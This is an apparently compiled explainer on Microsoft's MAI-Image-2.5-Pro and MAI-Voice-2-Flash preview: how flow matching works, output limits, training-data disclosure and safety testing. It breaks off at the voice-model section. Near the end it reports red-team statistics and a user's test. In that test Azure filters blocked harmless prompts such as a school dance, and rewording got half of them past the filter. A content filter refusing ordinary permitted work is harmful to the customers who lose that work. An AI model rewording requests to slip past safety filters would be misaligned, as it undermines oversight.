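# Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash: the July 2026 public preview

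## What Microsoft released in July 2026

Microsoft's generative AI model MAI-Image-2.5-Pro makes and edits images according to written instructions, and its MAI-Voice-2-Flash model turns text into speech. Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models and gives them all the prefix "MAI", opened both to outside developers in a public preview on July 23, 2026. This meant that any customer could use the models, but Microsoft gave no guarantee of service. Developers could pay to use them through Microsoft Foundry, the company's cloud service for AI models, or try them on the MAI Playground, a public website.

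MAI-Image-2.5-Pro is for customers, typically creative studios, who care more about picture quality than cost. Microsoft AI's announcement, *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026), recommends it for "hero imagery" (the large lead picture of an advertisement or web page), detailed editing, and pictures that need exact lettering. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026) also suggests using it for packaging, posters, portraits and product shots, and for repairs to existing pictures, such as removing an object or cleaning up motion blur.

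MAI-Voice-2-Flash is for live conversation, above all on the telephone. Latency, the delay between sending the text and hearing the speech, matters most there because callers notice pauses that audiobook listeners would not. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026), lists chatbots, call-centre agents and automated phone menus among the main uses, along with narration for visually impaired people and public announcements. The model generates speech in 15 languages. According to Microsoft AI, it runs twice as fast as the fuller model, MAI-Voice-2, and costs about a third less.

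The division released the most expensive model in its image family and the cheapest in its voice family on the same day. A later version of the announcement, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*, drops the hyphens from the model names but refers to the same models.

Only the first part of the announcement covers the two new models. The rest is a progress report on where MAI models already run in Microsoft's products. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026), published the same day, continues that report for those two products. Much of the later confusion about the release comes from people mistaking the progress report for a description of the new models.

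### What "public preview" means

Foundry is both a shop for AI models and a place to run them. A developer with a paid account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, deploys a model from the catalogue and gets a web address and a key. The developer's software then sends prompts to that address and gets pictures or audio back. In an April post on the Foundry blog, Naomi Moneypenny wrote that the aim was to give developers the latest models together with the tools, infrastructure and security to build on them (*Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

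A model in the catalogue can be a finished commercial product or a preview, for which Microsoft promises less. In its documentation for the MAI-Voice family, Microsoft warns that the preview comes "without a service-level agreement, and isn't recommended for production workloads", and that some features may be missing or limited. A service-level agreement is a vendor's contractual promise about, for example, how much of the time a service will be up, usually with some compensation if it falls short. A production workload is one that real customers depend on.

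The catalogue entries for both July models give their lifecycle stage as "Preview". The image model's entry, *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro* (Microsoft, 2026), has a version date of June 19, about five weeks before the release. The model card, dated July 23, still describes developer access as a private preview "expanding to public preview", and it lists training as starting on April 17 and "ongoing". Selected customers had probably been using the model for some weeks by then. The announcement opens with praise for the model from Rob Reilly, chief creative officer of the advertising group WPP, who would have needed to see it before the release.

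Microsoft also uses the preview label for other models. Its June guide to the image models on Foundry applies it to all four then on offer, including MAI-Image-2, which had been open to every developer since April. The company's marketing and documentation don't always agree on the label. When Microsoft AI launched MAI-Image-2-Efficient, a cheaper version of that model, in April, it told developers there was "no waitlist, no preview", but the June guide lists the same model, under the name MAI-Image-2e, as a preview. A developer deciding whether to build a business on one of these models should probably go by the documentation.

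Microsoft also limited how many requests a customer could send per minute. According to the guide, the limit for MAI-Image-2.5 ranged from two on the lowest paid tier to twelve on the highest, compared with nine to ninety for the older MAI-Image-2. Two images a minute is enough for a design agency but not for an app with thousands of users, unless Microsoft grants it a larger quota on request. These figures predate the Pro model, which may have had its own limits.

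On the day MAI-Voice-2-Flash entered preview, Microsoft AI reported that the model already powered Dynamics 365 Contact Center, the software Microsoft sells to companies that run call centres. Microsoft advises outsiders against relying on a preview, but the preview label governs the terms on which outside developers rent the model. Microsoft can put a model into its own products whenever its product teams are satisfied with it, and can fix or replace that model without breaking a promise to anyone who built on it directly.

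Outside developers risk having a model withdrawn. OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, also dates the release of MAI-Voice-2-Flash to July 23. Its current page, *Microsoft AI* (2026), lists the model as retiring there on December 31, 2026, a little over five months later.

### From the first in-house models to July 2026

Microsoft had spent years backing models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before its own AI division, led by Mustafa Suleyman, showed its first models on August 28, 2025. *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the announcement put the division in open competition with OpenAI. Suleyman argued that a company of Microsoft's size must have the expertise to build the strongest models itself.

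One of that day's two models, MAI-Voice-1, generated speech. Microsoft AI said it could produce a minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models. Microsoft was already using it for news readings and podcasts in Copilot, its AI assistant. The other, MAI-1-preview, was a text model trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 processors. It opened for public testing on LMArena, a site where visitors compare different models' answers and vote.

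Microsoft announced its first in-house image model, MAI-Image-1, a little later, in October 2025. Neowin's *Microsoft is making one of its best AI models faster and cheaper* describes it as far behind its rivals. MAI-Image-2 followed on March 19, 2026 and did much better, putting Microsoft among the top three developers on Arena's text-to-image ranking. At first, only selected customers such as WPP could build on it. Everyone else could use it in the Playground or wait for it to reach Copilot and Bing Image Creator.

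On April 2, Microsoft opened MAI-Image-2, MAI-Voice-1 and a new transcription model, MAI-Transcribe-1, to every developer (Suleyman, 2026, *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*). The voice model was already seven months old and the image model two weeks old, but Microsoft now sold its own models alongside other companies' in Foundry. Moneypenny described all three as public previews.

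Twelve days later, Microsoft AI began to split its image models into tiers by offering MAI-Image-2-Efficient at a price about 41 percent below that of MAI-Image-2. It intended the cheaper model as a "production workhorse" for large batches of product shots and marketing pictures, and MAI-Image-2 for final artwork, portraits and longer passages of text. The later families are split in the same way.

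The largest batch came on June 2 at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. In the keynote (text in *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026), Microsoft AI announced seven models, counting each Flash version separately: MAI-Image-2.5 and MAI-Image-2.5-Flash for generating images, MAI-Voice-2 and MAI-Voice-2-Flash for generating speech, MAI-Transcribe-1.5, the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, and the programming model MAI-Code-1-Flash. Hajdari (2026), in *Microsoft launches its own AI models to take on OpenAI and Anthropic*, took the batch as a sign that Microsoft wanted to cut costs and compete directly with the AI companies it had invested in.

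MAI-Image-2.5, presented at Build, could edit pictures supplied by the user, a feature that MAI-Image-2 lacked and several of Microsoft's own products needed. Microsoft also introduced MAI-Voice-2-Flash at Build as the choice for voice agents that have to answer immediately, but developers had to wait until July 23 for the preview. MAI-Image-2.5-Pro did not appear in the keynote.

### The two families

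By the end of July Microsoft was offering three tiers of one image model and two of one voice model.

| Model | Announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | July 23, 2026 | Highest quality: lead images, detailed edits, exact lettering |
| MAI-Image-2.5 (the standard tier) | June 2, 2026 | High-quality generation and precise editing at a middle price |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | June 2, 2026 | Fast, cheap generation and editing in large volumes |
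| MAI-Voice-2 | June 2, 2026 | The most expressive speech: audiobooks, narration, branded assistants |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | June 2, 2026 (preview from July 23) | Quick replies in live conversation: voice agents, call centres |

The names are easy to mix up. "MAI-Image-2.5" is the name of the standard tier and also the stem of the other two names, so "the MAI-Image-2.5 model" can refer to one model or loosely to all three. In June, Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* described the standard tier as the one for "maximum fidelity". Seven weeks later Pro took over that role, at more than twice the price per unit of image output, and the standard tier became the middle one but kept its name. Anyone who reads the June post after the July one could easily mistake the standard tier for Pro.

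The voice family has no Pro tier. MAI-Voice-2 is the quality option, and Microsoft's documentation lists latency-critical uses as outside its scope because the model prioritizes naturalness and expression. MAI-Voice-2-Flash is meant for those uses, and Microsoft reports using it in its call-centre software. For the image models, the company's July progress report mentions only the standard tier, not Flash or Pro.

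Microsoft AI said at Build on June 2 that MAI-Image-2.5 and its Flash version were available in PowerPoint and coming to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. It released MAI-Image-2.5-Pro seven weeks later, and the Pro model card lists only Foundry and the Playground as places to find it.

Microsoft AI reported that PowerPoint, Bing and OneDrive use the standard MAI-Image-2.5, not Pro, and that the saving of "up to 84%" applies only to the GPU cost of image editing in PowerPoint. Thurrott's *Microsoft AI Announces New Model Variants, Minor Shift Away from OpenAI* says that Pro runs in all three products, and could lead readers to think that both new models already ran there at 84 percent lower cost.

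## How MAI-Image-2.5-Pro makes and edits images

MAI-Image-2.5-Pro is a diffusion model that starts with random noise and turns it into a picture step by step. Microsoft writes in the model card that it trained the network with a "flow-matching loss". A loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and this one teaches the network a continuous route from noise to finished pictures. The card gives no equations for the method, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues first published in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022).

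### From noise to picture

To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers. Each round of training takes one picture from the dataset, x₁, and a list of random numbers of the same length, x₀, and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The time t runs from 0, where the mixture is pure noise, to 1, where it is the picture. In between, every number in the list changes at a constant velocity, x₁ − x₀. The network receives the mixture, t and the picture's caption, but not x₀ or x₁, and predicts the velocity. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss over many pictures, noise samples and values of t.

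This is the standard form, as given in *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024). The 2022 paper by Lipman and colleagues keeps a small amount of noise in the mixture at t = 1, which makes the formulas slightly longer. Setting that amount to zero gives the version above.

For example, suppose a pixel's brightness can run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), its noise value is −1, and its value in the training picture is 0.6. The velocity is 0.6 − (−1) = 1.6. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.6. A pixel that starts at −1 and moves at 1.6 for a quarter of the time reaches the same value. So the network's input for this pixel is −0.6, and the correct output is 1.6.

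When a customer asks for a new picture, the software has no x₁ to mix in, so it starts from fresh noise. It runs the network to get a velocity, moves every number a short way in that direction, and repeats the process on the result. With four equal steps and perfect predictions, the pixel in the example would go from −1 to −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and then 0.6.

Generation needs more than one step because the network's predictions are imperfect. Many different training pictures can produce the same mixture. Suppose a second picture has the value −0.6 at that pixel, and the noise is also −0.6. Its mixture at t = 0.25 is again −0.6, but its velocity is 0. If the two cases were equally common, the network would minimize its error by predicting the average, 0.8, which is wrong for both. Early in generation, the velocity therefore points towards a blur of many possible pictures. As t grows, the mixture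 contains more picture and less noise, so fewer candidates fit it and the predictions get sharper. The prompt reduces the number of candidates from the start.

Lipman and colleagues proved that the averaged velocities carry random noise to the same distribution as the training pictures, so following them produces new pictures of the same general kind. Computing those averages directly is impractical, but the researchers also proved that training on one picture at a time, as in the example, adjusts the network, on average, in the same way as training on the true averages would.

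The 2022 paper also compared straight paths with the curved ones of earlier diffusion models, which can overshoot the finished picture and have to backtrack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the straight paths gave faster training and faster generation. A flow-matching loss works with either kind, though, and Microsoft doesn't specify the path in the card. The straight one is the likelier guess because it is the textbook version and other developers use it. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe one such model, an image editor from the company Black Forest Labs. (Their clock runs the other way, with noise at t = 1, so the signs in their equations are reversed.)

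A model of this type ordinarily runs its network 50 to 250 times to generate a picture, according to Batifol and colleagues. They considered that too slow and expensive for a commercial service, so they trained their own model further to need fewer runs. The model card for MAI-Image-2.5-Pro does not list the number of runs.

Microsoft's image models used flow matching before the 2.5 family. The *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) described the method in March in almost the same words.

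### Editing a supplied picture

To edit an image, a developer sends a JPEG or PNG file with a written instruction and gets a new PNG back. Microsoft's June guide, which covers the standard and Flash models but predates Pro, lists no setting for a mask, the outline that many editing programs use to mark which part of a picture may change. Users have to identify that part in words.

In the Pro card, Microsoft claims that the model can:

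- remove an object, replace it, or change its attributes
- update the text in a picture
- fill in part of a picture so that it matches the surroundings, which is known as inpainting
- clean up flaws such as motion blur
- adapt a layout.

Microsoft also claims the model accounts for lighting, scale and position, handles ambiguous instructions, and keeps a picture consistent over a series of edits. The card contains no test results for these claims.

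The card also doesn't explain how the supplied picture enters the network. Other developers' published designs give a general idea of how such editing works, though Microsoft may do it differently. In FLUX.1 Kontext, a separate network first compresses the source picture into tokens, which here are small groups of numbers that each represent a patch of the picture. The new picture's tokens begin as noise. The model puts both sets of tokens into one sequence, with position labels to distinguish them, and predicts the velocity of the new picture from the whole sequence and the instruction. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) treats this arrangement as typical of recent editing models and specifies that the instruction and the source tokens stay fixed while the new picture's tokens change at every step.

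The mathematics is the same as before, except that the network now has the source picture as an extra input. Each training example now needs a source picture, an instruction and the desired result, and Batifol and colleagues collected millions of these. They also trained the model on examples without a source picture, so that the same network could generate pictures from text alone.

In a design like this, the whole output starts as noise, including the parts the user wanted to keep, so the model has to rebuild even an unchanged background from the source tokens. If MAI-Image-2.5-Pro works this way, it had to learn to leave the rest of a picture alone, and it will sometimes do so imperfectly. Small deviations can add up over successive edits. In 2025, Batifol and colleagues reported progress on keeping people and objects the same across several edits, but still described it as an open problem.

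Developers have tried other ways of supplying the source. Extra tokens require much more computation because the network's attention operation compares every token with every other. A source picture as large as the output doubles the number of picture tokens and so roughly quadruples the comparisons among them. The model in *VIBE* (2026) avoids adding tokens by stacking the source and the noisy picture on top of each other, so that each token carries a piece of both. Batifol and colleagues also tried stacking, but it worked worse in their early experiments. Another model, Qwen-Image-Edit, processes the source twice, once for what it shows and once for exactly how it looks, as *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) explains. Microsoft's description of its model could fit any of these designs.

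Any model that removes blur has to generate detail. A blurred photograph of a number plate may no longer contain enough information to tell an 8 from a B. The model can still produce a sharp character that fits the blur but may be wrong. When Microsoft AI launched the standard model in June, it warned of "plausible but inaccurate or misleading visual details" and advised people to review pictures before using them in sensitive work such as identification, law, medicine or news.

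The same request can also give a different picture each time, Ganguly cautions in *Build a Production Editing Recipe with MAI-Image-2.5*, a Microsoft tutorial for the standard model. Different starting noise for each attempt would be enough to cause this. A studio that wants one particular result may therefore have to pay for several attempts.

### Size and resolution

The card lists the model at 20 billion non-embedding parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the non-embedding count excludes the tables that convert tokens into numbers the network can process. For comparison, one version of FLUX.1 Kontext has 12 billion parameters. Microsoft gave only a range of 10 to 50 billion for MAI-Image-2, so it isn't clear whether the 2.5 models are bigger than their predecessor.

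The card also gives a context length of 32K tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This matches the June guide's limit on the text of a prompt and is far more than an ordinary description of a picture needs. Yet Microsoft's Foundry catalogue lists about 131,000 tokens for Pro, and its entry for the standard model, Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5* (2026), gives the same figure. Microsoft doesn't explain the discrepancy. The larger figure may be a mistake in the older entries, since the entry for the next model, Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6* (2026), lists 32,000, which agrees with that model's card. Developers would be safer planning for 32K.

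The output limit is more likely to cause trouble. A picture can have at most 1,048,576 pixels (1024 × 1024). One side can be longer than 1024 pixels if the other is shorter, but the June guide requires at least 768 pixels on each side. In an earlier guide, Microsoft gives 768 × 1365 as an example that fits. That is about as elongated as the two rules allow, and very close to a 16:9 ratio.

| Picture | Pixels | Allowed? |
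|---|---|---|
| Square, 1024 × 1024 | 1,048,576 | Yes, exactly at the limit |
| Tall or wide, 768 × 1365 | 1,048,320 | Yes |
| Web banner, 1500 × 500 | 750,000 | No: one side is under 768 |
| Full-HD screen, 1920 × 1080 | 2,073,600 | No: about twice the limit |
| A4 page at 300 dots per inch, 2480 × 3508 | 8,699,840 | No: about eight times the limit |

At 300 dots per inch, a common standard for print read close up, a 1024-pixel square is less than 9 centimetres wide. Posters seen from a distance need fewer dots per inch, but a large one would still need many more pixels than the model can produce. This resolution is low for the uses that Microsoft recommends for Pro. A designer could use it to compose a poster or a package, but would then have to enlarge the result with other software, which has to fill in the missing detail. Even the lead picture of a web page would need enlarging to fill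 a full-HD screen.

According to Ganguly, the same pixel limit applies to edits. A phone photograph of 4000 × 3000 pixels would come back with less than a tenth of its original pixels, even if the user asked for only a small change. For someone retouching photographs for print, that loss could matter more than the quality of the edit. Microsoft raised the limit to 2,359,296 pixels (1536 × 1536) in its next model, according to the *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026).

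### How Pro differs from the standard model

Comparing the Pro card with Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) line by line gives no technical reason for Pro's higher price.

| Line of the card | Standard | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2, 2026 | July 23, 2026 |
| Architecture | Diffusion, with a flow-matching loss | Same |
| Size | 20 billion non-embedding parameters | Same |
| Context length | 32K tokens | Same |
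| Largest output | 1,048,576 pixels | Same |
| Training dates | April 17, 2026 – ongoing | Same |
| Training data | Link to the MAI-Image-2.5 data summary | Same link |
| Ratings by human judges | Scores in seven categories and overall | Same procedure, but no scores |
| Arena ranking | Top three | None given |
| Where to use it | Foundry, MAI Playground, PowerPoint, OneDrive Photos | Foundry, MAI Playground |

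Microsoft also describes the two models' capabilities in nearly identical terms. In the Pro card, it writes that the model "was rebuilt from the ground up" for editing, but it had used the same sentence for the standard model in June and used it again for MAI-Image-2.6 in September, so the sentence doesn't necessarily mean that Pro is a new design. In the launch announcement, Microsoft AI calls Pro its "highest-fidelity image model to date" but doesn't explain how it achieved this.

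Any explanation is therefore conjecture. Pro may use more computation for each picture, for example by taking more steps from noise to image. This would fit the identical parameter counts and the higher price, though the price is weak evidence because Microsoft may just charge what creative studios are willing to pay. As a precedent, Black Forest Labs sells a "max" version of FLUX.1 Kontext that uses more computing power, and Batifol and colleagues found that it made better pictures than the "pro" version.

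Pro could also be a later snapshot of the same training run. The catalogue dates the standard version June 2 and the Pro version June 19, and both cards list training as still under way. The card for MAI-Image-2.6 gives the same size and starting date, and an end date of July 22, the day before Pro's release. All three models might come from one run that Microsoft saved at different points, unless it copied the starting date from card to card. Seventeen more days of training could improve the pictures, but wouldn't by themselves make each one more expensive to generate.

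Microsoft may also have given Pro a different final round of training, perhaps on pictures chosen for their quality. The models' shared data summary, Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026), can't settle this because it was last updated on May 31, before the date of the Pro version. More than one of these explanations could be true. Timing both models on the same requests would be a simple first test of whether Pro uses more computation per picture, although a difference in hardware could also make it slower.

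## Training data and safety testing of the image model

In the July announcement, Microsoft AI said it trained its in-house models on "clean, traceable, enterprise-grade data, without distillation from third-party models". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The claim covers the whole MAI family and is partly a sales argument. Courts are still deciding when AI companies may train on other people's work, and Gizmodo understood Microsoft to be arguing that businesses run less legal risk with a model whose data they can trace. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) also gives an engineering reason: developers who can't account for what shaped a model can't fully understand or improve it.

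In June, Microsoft made a stronger claim about its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, announcing that it had trained the model on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the phrase on his blog the same day. He later added that, according to the model's technical paper, Microsoft had crawled about 1.2 trillion public web pages and kept 794 billion after filtering. In the June 8 revision of the launch post, *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) calls the data only "clean" but still denies relying on "unlicensed or opaque data". The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* argues that Microsoft does what every other AI company does but markets its data as especially clean.

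MAI-Thinking-1 works with text. For the image model, readers can compare the claim with Microsoft's data summary for MAI-Image-2.5, which the Pro model card references.

### Why Microsoft publishes a data summary

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the model's training data, using a template from the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026. Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. MAI-Image-2.5 came out in June 2026, so it gets no grace period. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3 percent would be several billion dollars.

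The summaries are meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, but they also have to protect trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) therefore doesn't require providers to list individual works or reveal the proportions of the data mix. Providers give the size of the dataset by ticking one of three very broad ranges.

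One summary may cover several models if the contents would be identical, but it has to name each of them. The May version names only MAI-Image-2.5. Pro probably used the same data, because it came out between that model and the next models in the family, and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) lists the same sources and collection period as the May version. The later summary names the Flash version as well as the main model.

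### Where the pictures came from

The template sorts training data by origin. This is what Microsoft discloses about each kind for MAI-Image-2.5:

| Source | What Microsoft discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Text and images from Wikipedia | Names of the other datasets |
| Collections licensed from rights holders | Such agreements exist, for images | The licensors (the template doesn't ask for them) |
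| Other private collections | Pictures and captions of objects, scenes and people | The suppliers, because the contracts are confidential |
| Web crawl | Pages collected by Bingbot, February 2024 to May 2026 | Names of the websites |
| Users' data | None used, from the model or from other Microsoft services | |
| Synthetic data | AI-written captions and computer-rendered pictures | The number of captions, and most of the models that wrote them |

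The dataset contains more than a billion images. That is the template's highest range, so the true figure could be much higher. All the text is in English, though the images come from websites around the world, with Japanese, German, Russian, Chinese and Brazilian addresses prominent among them. The model may therefore handle prompts in other languages less well, but Microsoft doesn't report testing this.

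Microsoft says the training data excludes pages behind paywalls, sites on a US government list of piracy markets, and sites that have opted out. Site owners can opt out through tags in their pages or through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers such as Bingbot, which indexes the web for Microsoft's Bing search engine, what to avoid. Microsoft then screened the remaining images for duplicates, watermarks, poor quality and unsafe content.

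Whoever runs a website controls these opt-outs, and that is often not the person who took the picture. Microsoft says the crawl is "skewed towards a handful of large social platforms and hosts". A photographer who posts on a social platform can't edit the platform's robots.txt, and can do even less about copies that other people post elsewhere. Microsoft applied each robots.txt file as it stood when it accessed the data for training, so a site that opts out now is too late to affect this model.

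Microsoft doesn't name the platforms, and instead describes a "blend" of image hosts, blogs, social platforms, shops and regional portals. In its template, the Commission asks for a list of the top 10 percent of domain names, measured by the amount of content taken from each, and gives "example.com" as the format. The template is clear enough, though Microsoft might cite the Commission's explanatory notice, which refers to a summary "in a summarised narrative form". *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found no provider that named the specific sites it crawled.

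In answer to a question that isn't in the template, Microsoft says the dataset includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and refers to the private collections from third parties. That answer is too narrow, because the crawled pictures must also include a great deal of protected work. In most countries a photograph is under copyright from the moment someone takes it, even if it later appears on a public web page.

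Using such work may be legal. EU law allows text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, and The Decoder expects Microsoft to rely on fair use in the United States. But "clean" can't mean that all the data was licensed. It could mean only that Microsoft filtered the data, which the summary supports, though it gives no figures on how well the filters worked. The data may be "traceable" within Microsoft, which could have a record of where every picture came from, but customers can't trace it, and artists can't find out whether a particular picture is in the dataset.

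### Captions written by other models

To learn to follow instructions, an image model needs pictures paired with text that describes them, but the text on the web is often poor. Microsoft's crawl collected alt text, the short description that a web page stores for people who can't see an image. A shop might give a photograph the alt text "summer sale", when a useful caption would be "a yellow raincoat on a wooden hanger against a white wall". A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and writes text, can produce useful captions in bulk. These are called synthetic captions.

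Microsoft reports "extensive recaptioning", partly to make the captions match the images more closely and partly to avoid sensitive content. It also used a 3D graphics program to create synthetic images of billboards and other objects with words on them, to improve the model's spelling.

At least one of the captioning models came from another company. Microsoft gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which captioned about 1,000 images.

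There is a good case that this isn't distillation. GPT-4o supplied only text, so its output can't have trained MAI-Image-2.5 to imitate another company's image generator. It was also used for fewer than one image in a million. The Commission takes a similar view. The section of its template on synthetic data and distillation excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data" and gives text descriptions of images as an example. Under that rule, Microsoft didn't have to mention GPT-4o.

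On the other hand, Microsoft's claim not to use distillation has no exceptions. Suleyman spoke of "absolutely zero distillation", though he was talking about MAI-Thinking-1. If distillation means any training on another model's outputs, model-written captions count, because the image model learns from them which words go with which pictures. It also picks up the captioner's habits. For example, if the captioner calls every sailing boat a yacht, the image model will learn to draw sailing boats for "yacht". Microsoft argues against distillation partly because an imitator stays tied to its teacher's design choices, and the same is true of captions to a small extent.

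The objection is minor for 1,000 images, but the rest of the captions matter more. Microsoft doesn't disclose how many images it recaptioned, and describes the models it used for synthetic data only as "Microsoft licensed or open-source". In a dataset of this size, extensive recaptioning could mean hundreds of millions of captions, and other companies' models might have written most of them. This still wouldn't amount to copying an image generator, but it would be hard to reconcile with the argument that a developer should be able to account for everything that shaped its model.

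Another ambiguous line in the summary could be more serious. Microsoft writes that the private collections it obtained from third parties include "synthetic image-based text captions and images". Probably only the captions are synthetic. But if "synthetic" also describes the images, the model may have trained on the output of someone else's image generator, which would much more clearly be distillation.

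### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't check the training data directly, because they have no access to the dataset, the contracts, the list of websites or the captions, but they can judge how much Microsoft disclosed. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Microsoft's public summary of MAI-Image-2.5's training content a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). OpenAI's GPT Images 2.0 gets the same grades. Midjourney gets a D and a D+, while Bria AI's FIBO gets a B+ and an A+, so a company can sell an image model and still disclose much more than Microsoft does.

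Small differences between grades probably don't mean much. The summary for MAI-Image-2.6 repeats its predecessor's almost word for word, yet it gets a C for usefulness instead of a D+. The AI Accountability Lab's marks for each section are more informative. Its *MAI-Image-2* (2026), which covers the model before 2.5, gives the section on crawled data 80 percent for transparency but only 40 percent for usefulness. The section on public datasets gets 30 percent for transparency.

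The AI Office can demand information and corrections from providers, though the Commission has ruled out checking work by work whether a provider used particular content. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. For rights holders, the Commission only recommends that providers say, on request, whether they scraped a particular website, and providers can refuse.

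### Filters and red-teaming

Microsoft uses classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, to remove sensitive material from the training data so that the model has fewer examples of it to learn from. Once the model is in use, one filter checks the customer's prompt and another checks the finished picture. In the Pro card, Microsoft says the aim is to produce fewer violent, gory or sexual images, "even when requested by a user". It also warns that image models generally can still produce harmful pictures despite such measures, and lists depictions of public figures and copies of trademarked material among the common risks.

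Microsoft discloses much less about illegal content. The Commission's template is where it asks providers to describe how they keep such content out of the training data, especially child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, and it suggests measures such as blacklists and keyword filters. Microsoft answers in one sentence that it follows applicable laws and best practices.

Microsoft tested the safeguards with red teams, groups of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The teams tried everything from simple requests to advanced attacks, and brought in specialists on particular kinds of harm. They tested the model before and after Microsoft added its safeguards. When an attack succeeded, the developers worked on a fix and the red team tried again.

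Testing the model before and after safeguards are applied is sensible because it can show how much they achieve. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 hostile prompts produced a harmful picture beforehand and 10 did so afterwards. A customer would then know that the filters stop most attacks and that the model is dangerous without them. Microsoft publishes no such numbers for Pro, and the card doesn't give the number of prompts or the weaknesses that remained. Microsoft describes the next model's safety as "broadly consistent with the prior model version", but hasn't published the results for either model.

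OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* is an example of what a developer can publish. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to make its image models break its rules, ran them through the complete system with all filters on, and counted three outcomes.

| Outcome | GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | ChatGPT Images 2.0 (the previous version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
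| Unsafe picture blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

About one in ninety hostile prompts to Sunburst produced a forbidden picture that passed the filters. The rate varied by subject, from zero for extremism to 2.86 percent for the category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The apparent improvement over the previous version could be chance, since none of the differences in the last row is statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that an automated system labelled the results and may have made mistakes. It also says the prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary customers should see unsafe pictures far less often.

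OpenAI's customers have a safety figure to start from, which Microsoft's customers lack, but none of this shows that OpenAI's models are safer. Showing that would require running the same prompts on both systems, preferably with a tester who works for neither company.

OpenAI also explains that it marks its pictures as AI-made with a metadata label and an invisible watermark. The Pro card doesn't mention marking, though Microsoft may still do it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists machine-readable marks on AI-generated content among the EU rules that took effect on August 2.

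### Harmless requests refused

Filters can also be too strict. OpenAI's published test can't measure how often legitimate prompts are blocked because it contains only hostile ones, and Microsoft gives no figure for this in the Pro card. When Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1, it said that its models "must not refuse legitimate requests under the guise of safety and compliance" and that it had trained that model to treat needless refusal as a defect. The Pro card has no comparable statement about the image filters.

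One user's test suggests that the standard model has this problem. In the test, published on the website Nate's Image Model Arena, Azure's safety filters blocked 10 of the 40 prompts given to MAI-Image-2.5. The blocked prompts included a 1950s school dance, a 1980s roller disco, two advertisements with a person eating a burger, and all five fashion and glamour portraits.

The tester then reworded the blocked prompts, and half of them went through. The dance and disco prompts needed only more neutral wording. The "pinup centerfold" prompt went through when the tester changed the phrase to "tasteful vintage fashion magazine page", and two of the fashion prompts went through when the tester replaced the person with a mannequin. The burger advertisements failed even after several rewrites. The tester also found faults in the pictures the model produced, such as computers facing away from the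 people using them, and called the model "a hard do-not-use".

A single test of 40 prompts can't establish that a quarter of prompts are blocked, a rate that would be a serious nuisance for an advertising agency. Even if the prompts had been a random sample of what customers ask for, the true figure could plausibly be from about 14 to 40 percent. One person chose them, though, and included many pictures of people and a whole group on glamour, where a filter for sexual content is most likely to misfire. A pinup centrefold is arguably a borderline request. The test covered the standard model, not Pro, and the tester reached it through OpenRouter, so a developer working directly in Foundry might get different results. Since the blocks came from Azure's filters, Microsoft could loosen them at any time without retraining the model.

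## How MAI-Voice-2-Flash works and how well it performs

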